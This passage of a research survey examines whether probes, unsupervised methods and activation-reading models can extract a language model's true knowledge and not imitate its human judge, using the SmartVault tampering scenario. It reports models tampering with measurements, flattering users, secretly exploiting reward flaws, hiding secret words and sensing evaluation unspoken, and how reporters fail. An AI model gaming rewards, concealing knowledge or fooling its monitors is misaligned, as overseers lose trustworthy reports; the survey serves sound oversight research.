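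A probe that follows the character's opinion is doing something like simulating a person, but the labels for the easy cases were statements about numbers, not that character's judgments. The probe therefore had not learned to predict the judge who supplied its labels. The result is better evidence that a method can pick up the wrong feature when that feature is prominent. A person's likely beliefs might be such a feature in a model that is good at predicting people.

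Measurement tampering is even closer to the original story. It happens when an AI system makes several measurements indicate success without achieving it, as when a thief's trick makes every sensor in the vault show normal readings. Roger and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for it, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists as recent experimental work on eliciting latent knowledge. In the benchmark, sensors replace the human judge. A detector that tracks the sensors disagrees with one that tracks the real outcome only on examples with tampering, and the researchers who built those examples know which detector is right.

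A benchmark of this type can therefore meet the first, third and fourth conditions together, which the other experiments rarely do. The second still requires separate evidence that the model has noticed the tampering, because a model that missed it would also report success. Sensors are also easier to understand than people. Simulating a few sensors only requires predicting their readings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to simulate a person who reasons about them.

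### Telling the model who is judging

In most of these experiments, the model has to infer how reliable its labels are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues instead add a short description of the evaluator to every training example, such as how biased or easily swayed the evaluator is. When the model is in use, they describe a better evaluator than any it saw in training. They hope the model will learn how an evaluator's flaws affect the labels and answer without those effects when the described evaluator has no flaws.

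In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles with four labels, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it for articles under the new label "UNBIASED." An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. Llama scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method prevented a little under half of the drop that the biased articles otherwise caused. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

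In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned s, a number that represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. For testing, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all:

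| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate (agreeing with a wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| No description of the evaluator | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% | 21.6% |

Harris and colleagues repeated the training nine times, and the last row shows the average results. Six of the models learned to follow the description, while three stayed about as sycophantic as before.

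The test was also easier than it looks. Whenever s was below 1, the model got a higher reward for contradicting a wrong user than for agreeing. With s at 0.6, for example, it got 1 for telling the truth and 0.6 for flattery. The model therefore had direct practice at telling the truth to fairly strict evaluators, and only had to continue doing so for a stricter one. It never had to be right about something that every evaluator in its training had got wrong.

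Harris and colleagues present the method as an approach to the ELK problem, but it does not yet rule out the human simulator. A model can fit all the labeled data by learning to simulate whichever evaluator the prompt describes. If the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, the model might simulate an exceptionally careful person who still sees only the camera footage. The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful judges.

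The description could instead mention an evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows. To answer as that evaluator would, the reporter has to put the predictor's conclusions into words, and the training labels don't show how to do this. It might manage anyway, since a language model's training text includes stories with omniscient narrators and people who learn the truth too late. A fair test would include tampering that no evaluator in the training data could detect, and evidence that the model had detected it. Neither the articles nor the one-digit sums provide such a test.

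## Probe experiments on models that voice a false answer

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible. It computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of a network and turns the result into a score for "true" or "false." Like the SmartVault's reporter, it is trained on questions that people can label and then used to answer questions that they can't.

Suppose a model is speaking as a character who believes something false. Its activations might contain both the answer the model has worked out and the answer the character is about to give, and a probe could learn to read either one. The two answers are the same on questions the character gets right, so training the probe on correct labels for those questions can't determine which one it learns.

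### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models to test this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They started with eight open language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob.

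Bob's mistakes are systematic. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. He accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 312 + 45 = 457. He thinks a product review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how a model might store what Alice and Bob believe:

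| Hypothesis | What the activations contain when Bob answers | Could a probe recover the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent knowledge | Only Bob's answer | No |
| Context-independent knowledge | Both Alice's answer and Bob's | Yes |
| "Chameleon" | A central answer, either the truth or what a typical character would say, plus an adjustment to fit Bob | Yes, if the central answer tends to be true |

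A real model could also use some messier mixture of these.

In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of each question set in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured difficulty by, for example, the size of the smaller number in a sum. This imitates a situation in which people can label only simple cases, the model answers those truthfully, and nobody can check whether it also answers the rest truthfully.

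They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they then calculated what share of a gap the probe recovered. The gap runs from the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, which averaged 0.53 on hard questions, to that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The table shows the share recovered by five kinds of probe trained with labels. The last two read the activations for a contrast pair, which is the same question with each of the two possible answers attached.

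| Type of probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |

The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, although its training data included no Bob prompts and no hard questions. The activations therefore usually still contained the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so almost none of the information was lost.

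The probes' results depended on the layer. Early layers contained little useful information. In Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched what Bob was about to say. Two probes could therefore match Alice's labels about equally well even though one acted as a direct translator and the other predicted the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe scored nearly as well as at its best layer on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. This rule requires no knowledge of Bob's mistakes, so the vault's owner could use a similar one.

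Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts didn't follow the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts either. This favors the hypothesis that both characters' answers are available in both contexts. But the researchers think testing the chameleon hypothesis properly would require changing Alice's representation and checking whether Bob's answers change.

They did run a related experiment, in which they flipped the model's activations along a probe's direction to see how its answers to Bob's questions changed. Flipping along the difference between averages changed the answers much more than flipping along the other directions. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where that kind of probe best recovered the truth. So there is good evidence that these layers contain the truth, but weaker evidence that the model uses it when it answers as Bob.

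An owner who couldn't get the right answer from a model might still want a warning. The researchers fitted a detector to the outputs of probes at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions, to flag anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. With logistic regression probes, its AUROC was perfect on multiplication but only 0.78 on book authorship, where fine-tuning had barely taught the models Bob's mistakes. A detector that reacted only to the name Bob should have done about equally well on both.

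### Why planted errors may be easier to see through

Human mistakes in ordinary training data differ from Bob's in several ways that probably make them harder to separate from the truth.

Half of each quirky model's fine-tuning trained it to answer correctly as Alice, which directly favored continuing to work out the truth. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules triggered by a single word. A model can learn this by keeping its earlier computation and changing the answer near the end, which would explain why the middle layers still held the truth. A model trained on one person's labels has no separate set of correct answers like Alice's to learn from, and nothing in the prompt marks which labels are wrong. Mallen and colleagues suggest testing models without such a marker, trained on more natural supervision such as people's preferences.

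They also changed the models as little as possible, adding a small set of new weights instead of retraining everything. Full fine-tuning lowered the best method's recovered share from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model. Wording the questions in a mixture of prompt formats also lowered the average across methods, from 63% to 41% with the open model Mistral 7B.

Representing what two characters know also takes up little space in a model. A base model has learned about an enormous number of people, and the researchers think it implausible that the model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts where she doesn't come up. The truth might be useful often enough for a model to represent it in every context, but an experiment with two characters can't establish that.

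In four of the 12 datasets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The answer "yes" is a correct statement about Bob, so the model doesn't have to say anything false in these cases. Part of the task is to distinguish where Sydney is from where Bob thinks it is.

In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a probe that worked on planted flaws did little better than chance, which is a more direct reason for caution.

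The quirky-model experiment does well on three of the four conditions for testing a probe as a reporter. There is independent evidence that the model has latent knowledge of the correct answers, the training labels leave out the hard cases, and a truthful probe fits those labels as well as an untruthful one. But the labels come from Alice, who is right about the hard questions too. A probe that simulated Alice perfectly would count as truthful, so the experiment can't detect simulation of the judge, though it can detect a probe that follows whichever character the model is voicing. A human simulator never tracks the truth at all, and its usual way of answering goes wrong only on questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not focus on models of this kind.

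### Finding truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to avoid problems with labels by doing without them. The method, called contrast-consistent search, looks in a model's activations for something that follows the same logical rule as truth, which is that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true.

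The method starts with contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No." They then train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No," so as to minimize

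[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true." In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, though they also sketched a way to settle this without labels.

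Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were 67.2% accurate, and probes trained on correct labels were 83.7% accurate. So the method found something closely related to the truth, but the activations contained considerably more information about the truth than it recovered.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, much as the Codex researchers did with buggy code. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with activations from the first half of the network, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the second half, which produces the answer. This pattern fits the later finding about layers in quirky models. However,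 the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may not be due to writer imitation. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the researchers suspect that the cause may simply be that the format was unfamiliar.

Mallen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search on their quirky models. They also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). When fitted to Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and they rarely switched to Bob's opinion. Because neither method needs labels, both should be able to learn from the hard questions too. But when the researchers added those and Bob's prompts, the shares fell to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the simpler method.

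### A probe that reports Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy the formula, not only truth. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h(q) and p₋ = 1 − h(q) has probabilities that add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so its loss is 0. The feature could be whether a particular critic liked the film the question is about. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could compute it. As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, the loss allows several solutions, and inductive bias determines which one training finds.

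To see which one training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not whether the review was positive. In another version, the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of all the methods on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word.

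The probe may have been detecting a repeated word rather than Alice's opinion. If the prompt says that she "thinks it is positive" and ends with "positive," the word appears twice, and a probe that detects the repetition would give the same results as one that tracks her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues say that their results fit either explanation.

Another of their experiments avoided this problem by never giving Alice's answer to the test question. The model had to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The probes trained by contrast-consistent search differed only in their random starting weights, yet on texts about companies almost half predicted Alice's wrong answer, while most of the rest predicted the right one. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. An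 implied opinion can therefore mislead contrast-consistent search, but it did so less reliably than a stated one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the methods on TruthfulQA. The methods did better when the prompt began with the "Professor Smith" instructions that Lin and colleagues had used to encourage truthful answers. They also did better when the professor was removed from those instructions, so the character was not essential. But without an answer key, nobody could have known which of these prompts to trust.

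Farquhar and colleagues doubt that requiring more kinds of consistency would save the approach, because a model that predicts text well will also represent other people's beliefs, which are fairly consistent too. Burns has argued that a model may have only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, since predicting internet text requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Neither side has counted them. Even if the list were short, researchers would still have to choose from it, and the two most important entries, the truth and what a careful person would believe, agree on nearly every question we can check.

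### Labels that predict one another

Jiaxin Wen, who also led the study of models that mislead their judges, worked on a method that relies less on logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization. A base model labels a whole dataset, and the method searches for labels that make sense together. The score for a set of labels is

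α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where x_i is an example, y_i is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from all the others, which should happen if the labels all express one concept that the model has. The second part penalizes obvious contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as true. Without it, the search could collapse into giving every example the same label.

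Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The search therefore begins with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so as not to get stuck. The researchers then use the finished labels to fine-tune or prompt the same base model. Accuracy on four tasks was as follows:

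| Task | Standard labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The standard labels were correct answers, except for the chatbot replies, where they were one person's rating of each pair. Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the files and ran the method again. One of them also replicated it with separate code. They can't rule out that the Llama models had seen some of the benchmarks during pre-training.

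The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the questions cover common misconceptions. Labeling the answers by what most people believe would also have been coherent, but the method's labels were mostly correct. Still, people have written plenty of text correcting these misconceptions, and each prompt included a question about whether the claim was true. A model that imitates well-informed writers could have produced the same labels.

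The author-gender task comes closest to a case where the model is better at the task than its judge. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five people doing the same task were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% of the time on the examples they labeled for training, compared with 50% for guessing. With internal coherence maximization, which did not use their labels, the model reached about 80%, as good as with correct labels. Prompting the model with the people's labels did not bring out its full ability.

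The model may not have simulated its weak judges when it used their labels. There were only 48 labels, and nearly half were wrong, so they may just have been too noisy to convey the task. The judges were also close to guessing, unlike the SmartVault's owner, who holds a definite but false belief. A better test would use a judge who is confidently mistaken.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method should fail. They defined the better poem as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing. It can find a concept only if the concept is already prominent in the model. This seriously limits its use for the vault, because the predictor's knowledge of a theft might be spread over voltages and memory states, while a person's impression of the footage is a single, familiar idea.

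### When another feature is more noticeable

Canavan and colleagues measured how much a distracting feature lowers the accuracy of such methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as a base model. When a professor in the prompt favored one of the two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers altered the punctuation of one solution, and most stayed within 2 when they altered its tense. The researchers suspect that the professor's agreement is the most noticeable of the three features to the model.

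The methods had been more accurate on the same problems without the professor, so the model must have had relevant knowledge that they failed to extract when the professor's opinion was included. Part of the drop could still reflect the model's uncertainty, because a professor's opinion is normally good evidence and the prompt didn't reveal that this professor was right only half the time. A model unsure which solution was correct would have had good reason to lean towards the professor's, and a faithful reporter would report that leaning. The same applies to Farquhar and colleagues' Alice, the expert whose answers everyone copies.

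Their political statements came from a fact-checking website, and a statement's accuracy was unrelated to its political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method followed it, as it should. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still followed leaning more closely. The only exceptions were the methods that combined many principal components instead of relying on one. This test is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because a small model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a politician's claim is accurate. But it does show that the wording of the question had little control over what most methods found.

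Another test used comments from a news site. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except one matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels the examples using its own earlier labels. In these tests, Canavan and colleagues used it instead of internal coherence maximization, which takes more compute. Earlier work had found the two about equally accurate, but they may not be equally likely to pick up a feature other than the one the prompt asks about.

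Laurito and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Their method groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts each group's average, to try to remove a distracting feature along with the difference between "Yes" and "No." Canavan and colleagues tried it on the math problems with the professor, but it did not appreciably improve the results.

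### If human belief is the more noticeable feature

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs first in their diagram of features that may be more prominent than truth. They tested the stated opinion of one professor, not what people would conclude more broadly. But a model trained to predict human writing constantly has to use what people believe, so human beliefs could easily be among its most prominent features.

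Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and human belief is correct on 90 of them. The model's activations lie at +3 or −3 along one direction depending on what people believe, and at +1 or −1 along another depending on what is true. A probe that uses the direction of greatest variation would match human belief on all 100 questions, so it would be a human simulator even though it was trained without human labels. A researcher with an answer key would see 90% accuracy and might well conclude that the probe had found the model's knowledge. But all ten errors would be cases where people are wrong, and in the SmartVault those are the only cases where the owner needs the reporter.

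Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the same direction easier to find. Consistency checks wouldn't help much if the beliefs are coherent. A few questions that people are known to get wrong could rule out a direction that follows popular opinion, just as one labeled case of a fake diamond settled the two weights in the linear example. These questions couldn't rule out a direction that follows what experts believe.

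In this example the activations still encode the truth, as +1 or −1, just as the quirky models' activations did when those models answered as Bob. A probe would have to rely mainly on this weaker signal to match correct labels on all 100 questions, but the owner doesn't have correct labels for the ten disputed ones.

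## Tests of models trained to describe activations in words

A probe can be used only for the question it was trained on, but the SmartVault's owner wants to ask about the diamond, the camera and anything else that seems suspicious. Activation readers produce answers in ordinary sentences, which makes them much closer to the reporter in the theory. Most of their mistakes have little to do with imitating a judge.

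### How an activation oracle learns to answer

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model, the oracle, on more varied questions than Pan and colleagues used for their decoder. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, which is the model they want to read. They run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer, which gives one list of numbers per token. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive.

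After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two activations. The formula scales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from any layer have a size the oracle can handle. Replacing h instead of adding to it made the activations grow far too large during training.

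Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the oracle's answers match the correct ones. The researchers know the correct answers from the text, so nobody has to interpret an activation to supply them. Some questions are about an instruction given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle may receive activations only from the conversation that followed the instruction. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. For the rest, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded passage, so any text can provide examples. There are about a million examples in all, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours of processor time.

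Karvonen and colleagues then asked the oracle about facts that appeared nowhere in the text. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon," without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, in which the model followed a coded instruction and concealed it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of three such tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only prompts.

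Another test used models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people. The models were given only a person's name, and oracles had to use their activations to identify that person's favorite food, sport and so on. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models not trained to read activations. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The invented facts may also have been hard to find in the activations, since the fine-tuned models answered open questions about them with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

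### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle's training questions need known answers, which limits them to things researchers can work out from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that avoids this limit by checking each description against the activation itself. The method uses two models. The verbalizer describes one activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

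If h is the original activation, d is the verbalizer's description and R(d) is the rebuilt activation, training minimizes

L = E[ |h − R(d)|² ]

where E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary prediction, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of V.

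This formula does not require readable English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, and trained both models on pairs of summaries and activations. After this step the fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstruction improved, though on one test the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

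The descriptions have helped explain some odd behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. To learn this from an oracle, they would have had to think of the right question to ask, which would have been hard.

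In another case, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the description probably captured information that the model used to choose its answer. The second condition requires this kind of evidence. However, the behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

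The researchers also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never said it was being tested. There is no way to check these results against what the model believed, but the share of such transcripts rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal of being tested.

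Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Such confabulations were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and had no comparable way to measure how often the verbalizer's claims about the model's thinking are confabulated. Those are the claims a SmartVault owner would care about.

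Converting the verbalizer into an oracle did not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

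A reader is a language model with a great deal of knowledge, so its correct answers may come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A reader built with Pan and colleagues' method was right 64% of the time when it read Llama's activations. Llama also scored 64% when given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the reader scored 61%, while Ministral scored 68% from the text alone.

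The reader might still have needed the activations, because it never saw the text. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method matched or beat the reader in four of six categories and did worse in the two about athletes. So a reader could do well on most of these questions by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

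To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people. (Karvonen and colleagues later adapted this test.) In one version, the facts fitted the names, so that a person's name was a clue to their country. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third the facts themselves were fantasy. The table shows how often the reader named the right country, compared with the same model without activations:

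| What the target model learned | Reader | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled facts | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy facts | 0% | 0% |

When the reader was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was apparently guessing from the names, even though the target model had learned different facts. Part of the gap in the first row may be due to style, because the grading counted only the first 20 tokens and the model without activations gave longer answers.

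Li and colleagues then trained the reader on fantasy facts that the target model had not learned. A faithful reader should have found no answers in the target's activations, but this one gave the fantasy answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches could be chance. Karvonen and colleagues' better results with shuffled facts suggest that a reader with broader training can find some facts that exist only in the target model. Both studies are consistent with readers that use the activations when they can and otherwise answer from their own training.

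The same doubt applies to a result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They asked an AI investigator to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it on fake documents about flaws in the systems that score chatbot answers, and then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. With the verbalizer's help, the investigator could find the cause without seeing any training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained information from the fake documents. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information as well as on the activations. This might not matter to an auditor, who wants to find out what the suspect model knows, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what any particular activation contains.

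A model trained to describe activations can also appear to succeed by repeating the same word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions of models that had each been planted with a different word, and counted how often each word appeared. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models planted with other words. A describing model that produces "book" this often will be right fairly often about the model planted with "book", whether or not its descriptions reflect the activations.

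### An oracle that cannot read what it saw in training

If oracles struggle with fine-tuned models, an obvious remedy is to train them on activations from the model in question. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make them worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to give hints about one of five secret words. They then trained oracles with the same questions and method each time, changing only the model that supplied the activations. The table shows the results for models that gave hints willingly and had trained only on the secret-word game:

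| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model rarely reported "leaf" but did much better with "moon," and an oracle trained on the "moon" model showed the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse to discuss their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

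A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's activations near its last layers, with accuracy well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23, it gave the word a much higher probability. They warn that probes on the secret-keeping models may partly detect which model the activations come from rather than the word itself, and the same could be true of probes on the oracle. But the effect of removing the weights is hard to explain if the oracle had never represented the word.

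The training data are a likely cause. The secret word affected the activations in every example, but the answers were about other things, such as the tone of a conversation. An oracle could therefore learn to ignore this constant signal without doing worse in training.

This comes close to the worst case. The oracle apparently has the information, its training never tested it on the secret, and reporting the word when asked would probably have fitted the training answers just as well. But no judge with a false belief supplied those answers, and the oracle learned to leave something out rather than to give such a judge's answer. For the SmartVault's owner, this means a reporter can fail to pass on knowledge even when its labels don't favor withholding it. The experiment used only one base model and five words, so we don't know how common this is.

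### Whether an oracle knows when it is wrong

An owner could live with an unreliable reader that gave a warning when it was unsure. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several ways to measure confidence on four oracles and 20 secret words. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for every word, so guessing could succeed at most 5% of the time. The table gives the range across the four oracles. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one:

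| Source of the answer and confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes an answer, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100 | 22% to 43% | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| The oracle writes 20 answers, and the share that agree is the confidence | 22% to 43% | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Researchers compare the probability it gives to each of the 20 words | 53% to 65% | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The oracles' confidence ratings were useless for judging whether their answers were right. One oracle gave a rating of 100 almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to a tendency, also found in ordinary chatbots, to express high confidence whether or not an answer is right.

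Comparing the probabilities of the 20 words worked much better than free text because most wrong free-text answers weren't on the list. The oracle would write "secret" or "password," often copying the word from the question. When its free-text answer was wrong, the right word was still the most probable of the 20 in a third to a half of cases. Even when the oracle wrote 20 answers and none contained the right word, the comparison found it about a quarter of the time. A single poor answer is therefore weak evidence that an oracle has failed to read an activation.

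The SmartVault's owner could use the same method, since "safe" and "stolen" are the only two candidates, but checking calibration would not expose a human simulator. A simulator would write "safe" 20 times out of 20 whenever a person watching the screen would be sure of it. Its confidence would look well calibrated on every case people could check, but would be badly wrong when tampering fooled them.

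### Guessing, confabulating and simulating the judge

Suppose that an oracle reading the vault's predictor says the diamond is safe after a thief has fooled the camera. Several different failures could produce that answer:

| What went wrong | Where the answer came from | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the input | Footage recovered from the activations, plus the oracle's own knowledge | Change what the oracle knows but not what the predictor knows |
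| Confabulation | Whatever usually sounds plausible in such an answer | Ask again, or read neighboring activations |
| Simulating the judge | What the person who labeled the cases would conclude | Use a judge with unusual mistaken beliefs and see if the answers follow them |

Only simulating the judge is the worst case that Christiano and colleagues describe. Guessing from the input comes closest, because the oracle also ignores everything in the activations except what they encode about the footage, so in the earlier notation both answers depend only on v and q. But a guessing oracle does its own reasoning, so a more knowledgeable one might notice a fake that the judge would miss, while a human simulator would give the judge's answer however much it knew.

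Confabulation is easier to catch than human simulation because the false details a verbalizer invents tend to change from one token to the next, whereas a human simulator's errors would be as consistent as the judge's own errors.

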